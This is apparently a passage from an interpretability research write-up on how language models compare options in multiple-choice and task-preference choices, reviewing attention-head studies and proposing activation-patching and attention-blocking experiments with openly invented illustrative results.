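Kamath and colleagues asked the model when World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. A few heads at the answer position attended to 1945 because of a "correct answer" feature there. These heads favour correct answers in general, and more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Weakening the feature at 1945 and adding it at one of the wrong years changed the answer. The researchers changed the feature only where the heads compute their attention, so the experiment tested how the heads select an option.

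*Circuits Updates* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the same model can choose a wrong option while the feature is still stronger on the right one. The feature's strength on each option is therefore not enough to predict which one the attention heads will select.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found in *HeadVis* that one of these heads has a much broader role. None of the texts that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. In tasks such as classifying sentiment or continuing a dialogue, the head attended to tokens the network had marked as relevant and copied the content stored there. Features for different kinds of relevance are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single general function, though they examined only a handful of examples.

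If that is right, the same head could select a preferred task, provided the network marks attractive options in a form the head can use. The value-first account would then hold, with the comparison taking place in the attention weights. The evidence so far concerns correct answers and relevant content, and neither paper tested preferences.

### Options that cannot be marked on their own

A forum post argues that "correct answer" features can't be the only way models answer multiple-choice questions. Its theoretical reason is that a feature's value at one token can't depend on later tokens. If a question asks which of two hands would win at rock-paper-scissors, the feature has no right value at the first hand, because the winner depends on the second. The feature also fails if an important detail, or the question itself, comes after the options.

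The post supports this with an experiment on three Llama 3 models. Each model was tested on a set of questions on which it scored at least 90% whether the question came before or after the options. For each format, the author listed the attention heads that together accounted for 80% of the direct effect on the right letter. The lists were nearly identical, and the top heads came in the same order. When the options come first, the model can't mark the right one while reading it, because it hasn't yet seen the question. Since the heads are so similar across formats, the author concludes that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both.

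The theoretical argument is sound, but the head lists are weaker evidence. Heads with a large direct effect on the letter act near the end of the computation, and a model might use the same heads to produce the letter however it found the answer. A general head that fetches relevant content could also use a mark in one format and the option's meaning in the other. The author acknowledges that the two mechanisms might share heads and that the analysis omits indirect effects.

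The two counterexamples matter less for preferences than for exam questions. Preference cycles were rare in the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, so separate values could account for nearly all of those models' choices. A late instruction such as "Pick the one you like less" makes a mark for "correct answer" useless, but a mark for value would still be useful because the model could select the lower value instead of the higher one at a later token.

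A model that scores each option separately still makes a relative judgement when it selects the highest score. In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues argue that models may pick the least incorrect option instead of one that is distinctly correct. A softmax over low scores would also favour the least incorrect option, so this behaviour doesn't show that the model compared the options as it read them.

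### Marking items early and searching them late

Sharma and colleagues found that Llama-70B marks matching items as it reads them if the question comes first, but searches the list at the end if the question comes last. When the question came last, stopping 79 of the attention heads that do this search at the last token from reading the list cut accuracy from 100% to 22.5%, while doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%.

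To remove the marks, they replaced the states at each item with states for the same word in a neutral text. This kept the items' meanings but removed any record of whether each item matched the question. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first but stayed at 96% when it came last.

They also planted a mark on the wrong item. For example, if the prompt asked for a vehicle in a list that also contained a fruit and a musical instrument, they took the instrument's states from a prompt that asked for an instrument, and each other item's states from a prompt that asked for a different kind of item. They also replaced the states of the last two tokens at one layer with those from a prompt that asked for something else. When this layer was early enough, the model answered with the planted item instead of one that fit either question. When the question came after the list, planting the mark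 made almost no difference.

The two methods run in parallel. Without the marks, accuracy is still 46%, more than double the 20% expected from guessing among five items. When Sharma and colleagues took the search heads' queries from prompts with the question first and put them into prompts with the question last, the model found the new target about 40% of the time. So the model prepares a search in both formats but relies on it less when it has already marked the items.

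It is unknown whether a model must see the question before it can evaluate a task while reading it. Moving "Which of these two tasks would you rather do?" to the end of the prompt would test this. If a value patch at the option tokens still worked, that would suggest the model evaluates tasks without needing the question first. A patch that stopped working would suggest that it needs the question.

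In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a trained translator for each layer to see which words the model would output at the answer position if it stopped at that layer. On multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D became the top-ranked outputs in the first half of the network, and their order kept changing in the second half. On a sentiment task, "positive" and "negative" followed the same pattern.

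Gupta and colleagues confirmed that there are two phases by copying the state at the answer position from a sentiment prompt into a multiple-choice prompt. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state in early layers, but in later layers the patch made it answer "positive" or "negative", though neither was an option.

This finding is about the words allowed as answers, not the contents of the options. The late change in the order of the letters might be the comparison itself, or the arrival of a result that earlier tokens had already produced. We can't tell which from a translator that reads only the answer position. The late result of the patch is also partly guaranteed, as it is for any late patch at the answer position.

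### The gap between two sites in Gemma

In Gemma-3-27B, the best evidence comes from interventions at two token positions. Steering value at the option tokens changes choices in layers 17 to 26, and copying activations at the end-of-turn token changes them in layers 28 to 34. If both interventions act on the model's usual mechanism, information about the options moves from the option tokens to the end-of-turn token between those two layer ranges, and the model probably compares the options during that transfer.

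These bounds on where the comparison happens are loose. The second option's tokens may already hold the result when the transfer begins. The comparison may also come later, if the end-of-turn token holds two separate values. Removing the value direction barely changes Gemma's choices, so even the earlier bound may belong to a pathway that the model rarely depends on.

None of these experiments identifies which heads or MLPs compare the options. Attention at layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, which stood out in choices between rewards, may deliver decisions of any kind without comparing the options.

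### A two-by-two test

An experiment to isolate the comparison would vary each option's value independently. The recipient prompt offers the story and the proof after a neutral opening line. Four donor prompts replace that line with "You love fiction", "You dislike fiction", "You love mathematics" or "You dislike mathematics", padded to equal length. At every layer, we would copy the story's states from one of the fiction donors and the proof's states from one of the mathematics donors. Later tokens can still attend to the neutral line.

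This gives four combinations of high and low value. Writing $\mathrm{LD}_{HL}$ for the logit difference when the first option is high and the second is low, the effects of the two options are

$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mathrm{LD}_{HH} + \mathrm{LD}_{HL}) - (\mathrm{LD}_{LH} + \mathrm{LD}_{LL})\right]$$

$$E_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\mathrm{LD}_{HL} + \mathrm{LD}_{LL}) - (\mathrm{LD}_{HH} + \mathrm{LD}_{LH})\right]$$

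A positive logit difference means the model favours the first option, so both effects are positive if value affects the choice as expected. The numbers below are invented to show the results expected under each account.

| Account | High, high | High, low | Low, high | Low, low | $E_1$ | $E_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-first | 0.2 | 3.1 | −2.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Compare-on-reading | −3.0 | 3.0 | −3.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 6.0 |
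| Late evaluation | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Take the first option if it is good enough | 2.9 | 3.1 | −3.0 | −2.8 | 5.9 | 0.2 |

Both options matter about equally on the value-first account, but only the second, the proof, matters on the compare-on-reading account, because its copied states already contain the donor's result and cannot reflect the story's new value. The patch therefore has to cover every layer. If it covered only an early layer, the proof's tokens could attend to the patched story in later layers, and the grid would look like the value-first result.

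The last row describes a possibility that the three accounts leave out. A language model could check whether the first option is good enough and consider the second only if it isn't, without comparing the two. A utility model would still fit many of these choices, and the language model would show a bias toward the option listed first.

Each combination should run with the tasks in both orders, so that differences between fiction and mathematics aren't mistaken for differences between slots. A fixed order can mislead badly. In Kirin's results, one trained evaluator picked the preferred reply 94.9% of the time when it came first and 19.2% when it came second.

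The rest of the procedure could follow You and colleagues, who chose their layers in advance, took half the difference between the forward and reverse effects, and ran self-patches as a control.

### Blocking attention layer by layer

The grid shows whether value at the option tokens matters, but a flat grid could also mean that the donors failed to change the value. Blocking attention avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the donors. Before the softmax, we set a head's score for the blocked tokens to minus infinity, so their weight becomes zero and the remaining weights still sum to one. In these invented results, we block one route in all layers. An unpatched model favours its preferred task by 3.0.

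| Blocked route | Value-first | Compare-on-reading | Late evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the second option to the first | 2.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| From later tokens to the first option | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| From later tokens to the second option | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Value-first and late evaluation give similar results in this test because both require later tokens to attend to each option. The two-by-two grid separates them. Both tests distinguish compare-on-reading from the other two.

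To find the layers involved, we would start the block at different layers and keep it in place through the last one. Suppose that blocking later tokens from attending to either option leaves a logit difference of 0.4 when the block starts at layer 20, 1.7 at layer 24 and 2.9 at layer 28. Most of the information that later tokens use from the options would then reach them between layers 20 and 28. Blocking the second option's tokens from attending to the first in the same way would show at which layers, if any, information about the story reaches the proof's tokens.

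The block should leave the labels and the line breaks after the options readable, because otherwise the model may still choose a task but be unable to retrieve its letter. However, a line break can also hold an option's value, so the test should be run both with the line breaks blocked and with them readable to measure how much depends on them. Blocking a neutral passage of the same length would show how much disruption comes from the block alone.

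Once the layers are known, the same method can be applied to individual heads. Changing a single head may have little effect because other heads can compensate. On a different task, Kamath and colleagues had to change 3% to 10% of Claude's heads at once, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the rest. A search for the heads that compare two tasks would also need to freeze the other heads' attention patterns. If the search found a small group of heads, swapping their attention scores for the story and the proof, without changing the content they copy, would test whether their attention makes the comparison.
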